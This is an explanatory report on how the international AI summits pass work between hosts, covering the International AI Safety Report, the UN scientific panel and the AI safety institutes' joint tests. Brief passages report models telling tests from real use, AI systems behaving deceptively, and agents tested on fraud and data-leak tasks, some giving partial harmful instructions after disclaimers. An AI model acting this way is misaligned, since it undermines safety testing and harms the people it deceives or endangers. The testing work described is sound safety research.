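# How AI Summits Carry Work from One Host to the Next Without a Permanent Body

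## The summits and the missing permanent body

At the international AI summits, governments, technology companies and researchers discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted since, and Switzerland is next. The summits have no founding treaty, fixed membership, permanent staff or common budget, and each host decides whom to invite and what to discuss. Several pieces of work still continue from one summit to the next, including a scientific report, a network of government testing institutes and a set of company promises with a deadline.

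### The calendar

Hosts have come forward one or two at a time. At Bletchley Park, South Korea agreed to co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months and France agreed to host the next in-person summit a year later, according to the UK Government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). Both meetings took place slightly later than planned, and the mini summit grew into a two-day event with its own declaration. Shortly before the Paris summit, there were no public plans for anything after it, according to Velasco's *The AI Summit Series*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute.

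Planning now extends two summits ahead. In New Delhi, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, offered to host the 2027 summit in Geneva and spoke of working with the United Arab Emirates as host for 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, gives the Geneva dates.

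| Place | Date | Host | Official name | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration; Frontier AI Safety Commitments by companies |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
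| New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |
| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 (announced) | Switzerland | Geneva AI Summit | – |
| United Arab Emirates | 2028 (announced) | United Arab Emirates | – | – |

The gaps between summits have lengthened. Bletchley Park and Seoul were six and a half months apart, Seoul and Paris almost nine, and Paris and New Delhi twelve. New Delhi and Geneva will be sixteen months apart. Longer gaps leave more time for real work between summits, but they also extend the period when nobody in particular is responsible for that work.

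### From safety to impact

The summits' official names reflect a change of subject. At Bletchley Park, governments concentrated on "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union accepted that such models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The organisers of the Seoul summit kept safety as a theme and added innovation and inclusivity alongside it. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration there, and 27 countries and the EU signed a separate ministers' statement, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that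 campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, counts sixteen companies that made the Seoul safety pledges.

France then widened the programme to five workstreams: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation, trust, and global governance. Safety became one topic within trust. The trustworthiness of AI systems was one of seven pillars at India's summit, which also included skills and energy efficiency. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* explains these changes by saying that each summit took on the character of its host.

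How far safety lost ground in Paris is disputed. Before the summit, GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* described safety work as still a core component of the programme. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a later commentary for the British defence think tank by the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is much bleaker. It reports that participants discussed company safety frameworks and new security threats only off site, in hotels they had hastily booked, and the scientific report in a back room. Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped for a different summit and writes as a disappointed participant. But the location of the sessions is a matter of fact, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety was a core component.

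The Paris summit also ended in an open split over its declaration. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government said the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on national security. The American reasons are less certain. Observers at the time attributed the refusal to the language on diversity and inclusion, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. *The Times* reported that the Americans had wanted no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final text, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with the list of signatories, mentions environmental impact and the United Nations but not existential risk.

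Six of the 28 countries at Bletchley Park are missing from the Paris list: the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. China signed at both summits. A missing name does not always mean a refusal, although RUSI's commentary mentions several refusals besides those of the United Kingdom and the United States, without naming the countries.

A year later, all of the six except Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations as endorsers when the summit closed, and the list kept by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 92. Agreement probably came more easily because the declaration commits its signatories to so little. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and the signatories mostly "recognize" or "take note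 of" projects that others may join if they like.

Over the same period, the summits' declarations stopped referring to earlier summits. In the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders wrote near the top that they were building on Bletchley Park. In Paris, the signatories commended both earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They also listed events at which they would follow up on their own promises, including a summit in Kigali and the World AI Conference, but none of the events they named belonged to the series. The New Delhi Declaration mentions none of the three earlier summits.

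### What a standing body does

A standing body is a permanent organisation with its own staff, budget and mandate, which continues to exist between meetings. Its secretariat is the staff who do the daily work. The yearly United Nations climate conferences have a secretariat, which was established by a treaty that governments agreed before the conferences began. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, point out that the AI summits began with the meetings instead, and any institution would have to grow out of them.

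A standing body does five jobs for a recurring meeting. The AI summits have no such body, so each one falls to the host, a former host, or nobody.

A permanent body keeps records. For the AI summits, former hosts do this instead, each on its own government's website, and this works fairly well for the texts. When New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the summit, British officials added it to the declaration's page. Organisers' unwritten knowledge is harder to keep, such as who objected to which phrase or which company needed repeated reminders. Velasco and colleagues list patchy record-keeping and loss of knowledge among the drawbacks of leaving coordination to the host.

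A permanent body prepares the agenda, and its staff routinely put unfinished business back on it. Without one, each host chooses whether to return to that business, so a topic can drop out of the series without anyone deciding to drop it.

A permanent body can check whether participants keep their promises, and the summits have tried a modest version of this. For the leaders' session at Seoul, the programme in the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) provided for "a limited number of participants" to give an update on how they were fulfilling their Bletchley commitments. Such updates are better than none, and leaders may well prepare more carefully when they have to answer in front of their peers. But the updates are self-reports from only some of those who made commitments.

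A permanent secretariat convenes people between summits. Leaders come for a day or two and mostly approve what officials and experts have already worked out. Without a secretariat, a government has to volunteer to call those officials together beforehand, find a room and circulate the drafts.

A permanent body also holds money and staff. For the 2027 Geneva summit, the host government is supplying these. Switzerland plans to spend nearly 6 million francs on organising the event, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), and has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, as its delegate. Preparatory meetings will take place in the months before. These arrangements are for one summit, however, and nothing in the Swiss plans obliges the Emirates to take over the staff, the budget or the unfinished files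 in 2028.

Nobody has created such a body, partly because the loose arrangement had advantages. A host who can shape a summit around national priorities will lend it prestige, and a prestigious summit draws heads of government, whose presence gives negotiators something to bargain with. Velasco and colleagues credit this flexibility with much of the early political commitment, although they allow that the determination of the British and French leaders may explain the same result. A permanent body would also require governments to give up some control and to pay for it every year. Proposals for a light secretariat have circulated since early 2025. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), a July update to the earlier memo, found that the series still depended on informal structures, agendas driven by the host and an "ad hoc secretariat".

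### Carried deliverables

In place of a permanent body, the series has a habit of leaving work for the next host. A carried deliverable is a product or promise that participants take on at one summit and that is due at a later one or should continue until then. A declaration does not qualify by itself, because it is complete once governments have signed it. An investment announcement does not qualify either, however large. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI at the Paris summit, but this left no work for the organisers in New Delhi.

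The scientific report is the simplest example. After Bletchley Park, the British government told the UK Parliament that the summit had produced a plan for a "State of the Science" report under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern machine learning. An interim version was due at Seoul, so the organisers there already had a document on the risks of advanced AI to fit into their programme. In a small way, the due date replaced an agenda officer in a secretariat, because it brought the subject back without the host having to think of it. But it could not guarantee the report a prominent place. The full version was ready for Paris, where, if Ó hÉigeartaigh's account is right, it was relegated to the back room.

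A deliverable can arrive on time and still achieve little, so a single verdict of "kept" or "broken" would leave out a good deal. Five questions separate the ways a deliverable carried from one summit to the next can succeed or fail. They are meant only for comparing cases as different as a scientific review and a company's promise, and do not come from any summit document.

1. Did it arrive on time? The date that counts is the one the participants accepted when they made the promise, and a partial delivery counts as partial.
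2. Did the next host give it a place? A session on the official programme counts, as does a commitment in the summit's declaration. An event that participants organise for themselves in a nearby hotel does not.
3. Did it survive a change of policy in a government it relied on? Britain and the United States both changed governments between the Seoul and Paris summits, so most of the early deliverables have faced this test at least once.
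4. Did it keep its purpose? A new name or a wider remit may keep a project alive while turning it into something its founders would not have asked for.
5. Did someone have the job, and the pay, of continuing it? A named office with a budget is a clear yes. A sentence in which governments "look forward to continued cooperation" is a no.

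## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews existing research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many tasks, such as writing, programming and producing images. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how to reduce them, and it makes no policy recommendations. The Report began with the summit series. Bengio and a changing team of writers have produced an interim version and two full editions, each in time for the next summit.

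### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Thirty nations agreed at Bletchley Park to develop an independent international report on the risks of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver the report and gave him a secretariat inside its AI Safety Institute, a new government office for testing advanced AI models. The Seoul summit was only about six months away.

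The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a set of principles and procedures dated 1 February, called for one report in two stages, with a first version in the second quarter of that year and a fuller one in the fourth. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, then looked for writers. Its *Call for applications* sought people who had a PhD or were close to finishing one to work full-time for one to two weeks in March, drafting one or more sections of up to ten pages. The interim version came out in May as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Staff at the AI Safety Institute described it as the first time that representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN had together reviewed the evidence on advanced AI, and said that it marked the points on which scientists disagreed.

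The interim version was bound to have gaps, because writers had only two weeks to draft a section. But it let Bengio and the secretariat try out the whole procedure before the final text, which they could not have done with a single report at the end of 2024. They could learn how government nominees behaved as reviewers while everybody still regarded the text as provisional. Outside researchers also had eight months to point out errors before the full edition. The interim version probably gave the project some political protection too. Britain elected a new government in July 2024, and it is harder for ministers to drop an international report when half of it is already public than when it is only a plan.

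The full edition, by now under its present title, followed on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit. By the original rules it was a month late. The summit itself had slipped into February, however, so the delay did no harm. The British government's page records that the Report "was presented" in Paris, which is compatible with Ó hÉigeartaigh's memory of a back room. (He was later an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition, so he is not a distant observer of the project.)

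The New Delhi summit was another year away, so Bengio's team published two shorter "key updates" in the interim. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second, in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), shows how much had changed since the January 2025 text. Within a year, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete had grown from ones that would take a human programmer under ten minutes to ones that would take about half an hour. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It had also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes safety tests less reliable.

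A government that relied on a yearly report would have learned all this after the companies had acted on it. The updates shortened that delay. They were also the first parts of the Report timed to developments in the technology rather than to the summits, since no host was waiting for them. Even so, the half-hour figure was far out of date before the end of 2026.

The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced the second full edition from Montreal on 3 February 2026, thirteen days before the New Delhi summit opened (*2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). In a foreword, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said the summit would showcase the edition.

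### Who controls the text

When the UK government announced the rules, it named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, as one of its models. The resemblance is fairly loose. Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line and can argue for hours over a phrase. The AI Report's text is not subject to government approval, and its chair has the final decision on scope, writers and content, including the final wording.

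A team of more than 30 people drafted the 2026 edition under two lead writers, Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The writers then sent a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members come from governments and international organisations; to a group of senior scientific advisers; and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The advisers held a wide range of views and included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten human survival, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The writing team considered all the comments and used those it thought appropriate.

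Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Under the 2024 rules, the panel should meet at least twice for each report, with Bengio as chair. He and the secretariat try to get the members to agree, and if they fail, he decides. The members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees can ask for a footnote or an entry in an appendix. This is sensible because a government can record an objection without delaying publication. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page still described this arrangement after officials updated it in July 2025 for the second edition.

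The chair's authority is probably the main reason the Report has met its dates, but it also makes the Report a weaker diplomatic document than an IPCC summary. Governments approve IPCC summaries line by line, so they cannot easily disown them later. A government with a nominee on Bengio's panel has made no commitment to the Report's findings. The 2026 edition states that the panel gave only technical feedback and that neither the panel nor the Report endorses any policy or regulatory approach.

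According to the British government, industry leaders gave valuable input when they reviewed the 2025 edition of the report, and the writers included it where needed. The government's claim on the same page that there was "no industry or government influence" over the content is therefore too strong. A safer claim is that no company or government could veto any part of the report. Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, whose products are the report's subject.

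The secretariat keeps the report on schedule. It recruits writers, convenes the panel, collates comments and coordinates edits. It also advises the chair on whom to appoint and how to make the text suitable for policymakers, so any British influence would more likely come through this daily advice than through the panel, where the UK is one of many members. For the 2026 edition, the secretariat had fourteen named members, nine at the UK institute (now the AI Security Institute) and five at Mila. They are the closest thing the summit series has to a permanent staff, although they work only on the report and have no responsibility for the summits.

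### The second edition

Bengio and his colleagues narrowed the report's scope in 2026. They dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered, and concentrated on "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They kept cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons and the loss of human control over AI systems, as well as effects on jobs and on people's autonomy, so the report still covers more than catastrophic risks.

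Bengio gave two reasons for the change. A careful review is most useful at the frontier, where uncertainty is greatest, and a narrower Report would complement other efforts, including a new scientific panel at the United Nations. The Report justified its new focus by quoting the Bletchley Declaration on the particular risks at the frontier. It moved back towards the concerns of Bletchley Park while the hosts were moving away from them, and so has kept its purpose better than the summits it serves.

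India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, nonetheless wrote a foreword to the new edition. He began by recalling the mandate from Bletchley Park, a summit that the New Delhi Declaration does not mention. He wrote that safety in the Global South is closely tied to inclusion, strong institutions and fair access to computing power and data, but he also endorsed practical measures such as model evaluations and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A foreword takes little effort, but India was not obliged to provide one, and it shows that a government with quite different priorities was willing to publicly adopt an earlier host's product.

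### The missing American seat

The only change in the panel's membership between July 2025 and the 2026 edition is that the United States dropped off the list. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* list of 4 July 2025 has 33 seats, 30 for countries and one each for the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The 30 countries are the 28 that first signed the Bletchley Declaration, plus Mexico and New Zealand. The 2026 edition lists the other 32 members. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) gives the same total in its summary, 29 nations and three organisations, so the omission is not a mistake in the list.

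| | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 30 | 29 |
| International organisations | EU, OECD, UN | EU, OECD, UN |
| Joined | – | None |
| Left | – | United States |
| Seats awaiting a nominee | Australia, Philippines | None reported |

A country's representative can change between editions. Bronwyn Fox represented Australia for the 2025 edition, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025). Australia's seat was empty in July 2025, and the government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2026) records that Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, filled it for the second edition. Governments also differ in whom they count as an expert. As of July 2025, Brazil, China and India had nominated professors, Japan had nominated the chief technology officer of Sony Group, and many others had nominated civil servants.

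Countries have stayed on the panel more consistently than they have signed the summits' declarations. The six Bletchley countries missing from the Paris list all still had seats on the panel five months later, and Türkiye kept its seat in 2026. Governments seem to find it easier to keep an adviser on a scientific project than to sign a political text, perhaps because the adviser commits them to so little.

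The United States did not withdraw as soon as its government changed. It still had a nominee, a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce, in July 2025, more than five months after Donald Trump returned to office. When the second edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to put its name to the final one. The Commerce Department did not answer a journalist's question about the decision.

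American officials may have disliked something in the text, and their comments on it suggest that they were at least reading it. Or the decision may have followed from a general policy. At a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, the United States opposed every multilateral initiative to govern AI, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The general policy looks like the better explanation, because the panel's rules would have allowed an objection to particular passages to go into a footnote. But no American official has confirmed either explanation.

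In practice the Report lost little, because it did not depend on American money or staff and American experts still contributed. The writing group included researchers at Stanford, Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Berkeley, and the large American AI companies reviewed the draft. The loss comes after publication, when panel members are supposed to share and promote the findings in their own countries. No one now has that task in the American government, which has the most power over the leading AI companies.

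### One sponsor or a series?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that the summits don't carry the Report forward. On this view, it is a British project that happens to come out before summits, and it continues because Britain keeps sponsoring it.

The British government commissioned the Report, appointed its chair and employs most of its secretariat. The 2026 edition is Crown copyright, carries a serial number from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and lists a mailbox there for enquiries. The government also pays for work at Mila in Montreal. In April 2025 it gave notice that it would award Mila a £720,000 contract without competition, according to Kahl (2026) in *One Expert, Many Seats*, a newsletter article on Bengio's public roles. The government's first stated reason was Mila's unique relationship with Bengio as chair. The Report needed researchers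 and writers who answered to him, and Mila could employ them.

The contract also shows how much depends on Bengio. British law required an assessment of possible conflicts of interest before the award. The government confirmed that officials had made one, but when a member of the House of Lords asked to see the assessment or a summary, the minister replied only that the law required no more than this confirmation. Kahl alleges no wrongdoing, and it is not unusual to hire the chair's own institute to support the chair. But an arrangement built around one person would be difficult to hand to a successor.

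No country has joined the panel since it began, although the 2024 rules call for a review of its membership after each summit. The OECD gained a seat between the interim version and the first full edition. The panel's country membership still reflects the guest list of the November 2023 summit, and most of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration have no nominee on the panel.

In the 2024 rules, officials asked the secretariat to explore how the Report could continue beyond its first year, and hoped to announce a plan before the full edition came out. Under the plan that accompanied that edition, the UK would provide the secretariat only until governments agreed on a "suitable long-term international home", and Bengio would remain as chair for 2025. The UK government said in a press notice that discussions at the UN and among the AI safety institutes would inform the choice of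 home.

The secretariat for the 2026 edition was still in London and Montreal, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign that governments had agreed on another home for it. The only visible change was that the UK government withdrew the Report's page from its own site and directed readers to a separate one for updates and future editions. The OECD would be a plausible host, since it already has a seat on the panel and contributed research on future scenarios to the 2026 edition. But any new host would have to replace the UK's current funding, and the other participating governments have little reason to hurry while that funding continues.

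The Report is best described as a service that Britain, a former host, provides to the summit series. Britain pays for it and does the work, and the secretariat's staff list for 2026 includes nobody from the Korean, French or Indian governments. But without the summits, the Report would not have had advisers from 29 countries, including China, or a foreword by an Indian minister. The summits also gave it deadlines and an audience. Britain kept supporting the project after a change of government in 2024, and after refusing to sign the Paris declaration less than two weeks after publishing the Report for that summit. Its promise at Bletchley Park, and other governments' expectation that it would keep that promise, may well have helped the project survive both events. No other government has undertaken to continue the work if Britain stops.

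### The scientific panel at the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN created something closer to a standing body for the same kind of work. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The panel must publish one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, which it presents at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new yearly UN meeting for governments and others. Its reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

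| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Agreement at Bletchley Park, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Authors | Writers whom the chair appoints | 40 members whom the General Assembly appoints |
| Governments' role | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members, but do not approve findings |
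| Staff | UK AI Security Institute and Mila | UN technology office, with staff from two UN agencies |
| Resources | UK staff and a UK contract with Mila | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |
| Next publication | None announced | Annual report for May 2027 |

The UN panel has a stronger claim to represent the world. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Candidates must declare their financial, professional and personal interests. The General Assembly gave the panel no new budget, asking instead for staff support "within existing resources" and inviting voluntary donations. The Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms during a review that begins in 2027.

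Both organisations describe the relationship as complementary. They are right, at least in formal scope, because the Report now covers a narrow band of risks and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers nearly everything. Its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, groups its findings under seven headings, including education, human rights, culture and the economy.

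The overlap is greatest on the questions that matter most to the Report. The UN panel also reviews the progress of AI science, security and risk management. The central difficulty it describes for policymakers is that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Bengio and colleagues had called this the "evidence dilemma" five months earlier. Shared personnel probably explain much of the similarity. In March 2026 the UN panel's members elected Bengio as co-chair alongside Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, had held the UN's seat on the Report's own advisory panel. At the launch, in a statement published by the United Nations (2026), Bengio warned of growing evidence that AI systems behave deceptively, and said that science could not currently guarantee against catastrophic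 harm.

People who want to keep the Report separate from the UN panel can argue that it is faster. One chair with a hired team can settle a disputed paragraph in an afternoon, while the panel's 40 equal members from every region may need much longer. Bengio's team produced two updates in the autumn of 2025. But the UN panel has also been quick so far. It produced its preliminary report within four months of its first meeting, and it can issue thematic briefs on urgent subjects.

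American participation used to be another argument for keeping the Report separate from the UN panel. The United States had a seat on the Report's panel and was suspicious of the UN. When the UN panel was appointed in February 2026, an American representative said that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. But by then the United States had withdrawn its name from the Report, so the smaller forum no longer has that advantage. If anything, the Americans have since been more visible at the UN. A White House adviser spoke at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, although the delegation attended only at working level.

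The UN panel has not displaced the Report so far, because the two have not yet published full reports in the same year. The real test will come in 2027, when a government that already receives a yearly UN assessment may ask why it should also comment on a British one led by the same scientist, Bengio. The best answer would be a Report that covers frontier risks in more depth than a panel with seven headings can, and the narrower scope of the 2026 Report was a step in that direction. That answer would be stronger if someone other than Bengio had to judge whether the second publication was worth having.

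### Before Geneva

As of early December 2026, neither the British government nor Bengio's office appears to have announced a third edition. Bengio's last documented term as chair ended on 31 March 2026, and Kahl found no renewal. Officials may still be negotiating the next edition, or its permanent home, in private. But governments knew more at the same stage of the previous cycle. Bengio's advisers for the 2026 edition began planning in February 2025, a year before publication.

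If it followed the pattern of the last two editions, a report for the Geneva summit would be due in early June 2027, sixteen months after the previous one. There is still time to produce one. In 2024 the team went from published rules to an interim version in under four months, though that version covered less and had fewer expectations to meet. Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, the upcoming hosts, both have seats on the Expert Advisory Panel, so each has an official or adviser who knows the procedure and could ask for a new edition.

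The Swiss will have another scientific document available in any case. The UN panel plans to have its next annual report, the first comprehensive one, ready for the Global Dialogue in New York in May, about a month before the Geneva summit.

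## The network of AI safety institutes

Bengio's Report summarises published research. To learn what a new model can do, a government has to test it or trust the company that made it. Several governments have therefore set up AI safety institutes. The UK set up the first, which also supplies most of the Report's secretariat. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders said they wanted to link these institutes, and in November ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Network and its British and American members have since changed their names.

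### From Seoul to San Francisco

The institutes first worked together in pairs. The UK and the United States announced theirs at Bletchley Park and signed an agreement to cooperate in April 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Japan, Singapore and the EU set up their own offices early that year, and the UK formed separate partnerships with Canada and France.

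At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), in which they expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They listed steps that this "may include", such as sharing information about models, monitoring harms and building tests together. They set no date for a first meeting and did not say who would call one. In a press notice the same day, the UK government wrote that the agreement had "committed nations to work together to launch" the network, which is firmer than anything in the statement.

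The United States turned the ambition into a meeting. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the network at Seoul, and in September she and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, confirmed the membership. Kenya received a seat although it had not signed the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy had signed it but did not become members, although the European Commission's seat gives them some indirect representation. CSIS analysts argued that the United States should lead the network in its own interest, because the network would help to shape safety practices that mostly affected American companies.

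The promise made at Seoul was weaker than the one made at Bletchley Park to produce a scientific report, because it had no due date. It still led to a founding meeting within six months, probably because one government had the staff and a motive to organise one.

### What the members agreed to do

The institutes met in San Francisco on 21 and 22 November 2024, the same month as a separate conference there on company safety frameworks. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), they described the Network as a forum for technical experts and chose four priorities:

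- **Research:** to study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and share the most relevant results.
- **Testing:** to work towards common best practices, possibly through joint tests and by sharing the results of national ones.
- **Guidance:** to find shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test.
- **Inclusion:** to share information and tools with countries in all regions and at all levels of development.

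Each of the four paragraphs begins with "We plan" and contains either "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member can decline almost any particular request without breaking its commitments.

The statement leaves out most of what a standing body would need, including a budget, staff, a timetable of meetings, and rules for voting, admitting new members and settling disagreements. It does not mention AI companies, so the Network has no right to see a model, require a test or delay a release. Before the meeting, CSIS had urged the members to agree on deliverables, timelines and a leadership structure, but they agreed only on priorities.

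These loose terms made it easy for governments to stay in the Network. When Donald Trump returned to office two months after the San Francisco meeting, his officials had no treaty to leave, no membership fee to stop paying and few obligations to object to. The United States has been listed as a member ever since. But the same terms also allow members to contribute very little.

The first three summit hosts, the UK, South Korea and France, all belong to the Network, but the later hosts, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, do not. An organiser in Geneva who wanted the institutes on the programme would have to invite them from outside the Network.

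### A calendar of its own

The Network began at a summit but has mostly met elsewhere. All its documented meetings since San Francisco have coincided with one of two large machine learning conferences, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and NeurIPS.

| Date | Place | Occasion | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Seoul | AI summit | Statement of intent, before the Network existed |
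| November 2024 | San Francisco | The Network's own meeting | Mission statement and first joint test |
| July 2025 | Vancouver | ICML | Third joint test |
| December 2025 | San Diego | NeurIPS | New name, with the UK as coordinator |
| 2026 | Seoul | ICML | First best-practice document |

The table omits the second joint test because its results came out without a documented meeting. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) dates the results to 10 February 2025, the opening day of the Paris summit. The members worked to a different deadline for the third test. Slides from Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, show a schedule that ran from April to July and ended with ICML. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the results accompanied the Vancouver meeting.

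Meeting at research conferences makes sense for the institutes' technical staff, because the researchers they want to meet are already there. The conferences take place every year whatever governments decide, and a summit host cannot cancel or sideline the network's meeting. But heads of government do not attend, so the institutes have fewer chances to raise a problem with someone who has the power to solve it.

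### Three joint tests

The Network's most substantial work is its three joint tests, which were mainly meant to find out how institutes in different countries could test the same model and get results that others could trust. The first two used models that anyone could download, so the members did not need a company's permission.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead institutes | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
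| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Unnamed |
| Subject | Maths, reading and general knowledge | Harmful requests and cybersecurity | Agents: data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity |
| Languages | Several | Ten | Nine in the leaks and fraud strand |

The first test was a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. According to Korea AISI's slides, the testers used three standard sets of questions: GSM8K for school mathematics, SQuAD 2.0 for reading comprehension and MMMLU for general knowledge in many languages. They ran them on two software tools, Singapore's Moonshot and the UK's Inspect. Korea AISI reported that testing across languages was feasible, but that the teams needed to make their methods consistent.

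The second lesson matters because two teams can put the same question to the same model and report different scores if one allowed several attempts or marked the answers more strictly. Until institutes agree on such details, one government cannot safely rely on another's result, and each has to repeat the work.

The second test was much larger. The members translated 6,000 prompts, put more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts to the models and ran 40 longer hacking tasks, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and wrote the marking instructions, and other members supplied people who could read the answers. One of the network's main lessons was that these readers caught errors in the automated scores. In Kiswahili, for example, models sometimes added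 a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions. According to the Korean slides, marking was partly a matter of judgement and the translations were imperfect.

It is unclear whether the United States took part in this second test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of each member's role in the three exercises, counts it as a participant, but the Australian government's list of participants omits it. All sources agree that it was absent from the third.

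#### Agents in nine languages

The third test, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which are systems that plan a series of steps and use software tools to carry them out. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one led by the UK on cybersecurity.

For Singapore's strand, the participants assembled 158 tasks in English, half on leaks and half on fraud. They took most of them from public test sets and adapted some by turning requests for instructions into orders to carry them out. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. The teams then translated everything into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Singapore ran the tasks on two models, a large closed one and a smaller one that anyone can download. The tools were simulated, so an agent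 could try to transfer stolen money without any money moving.

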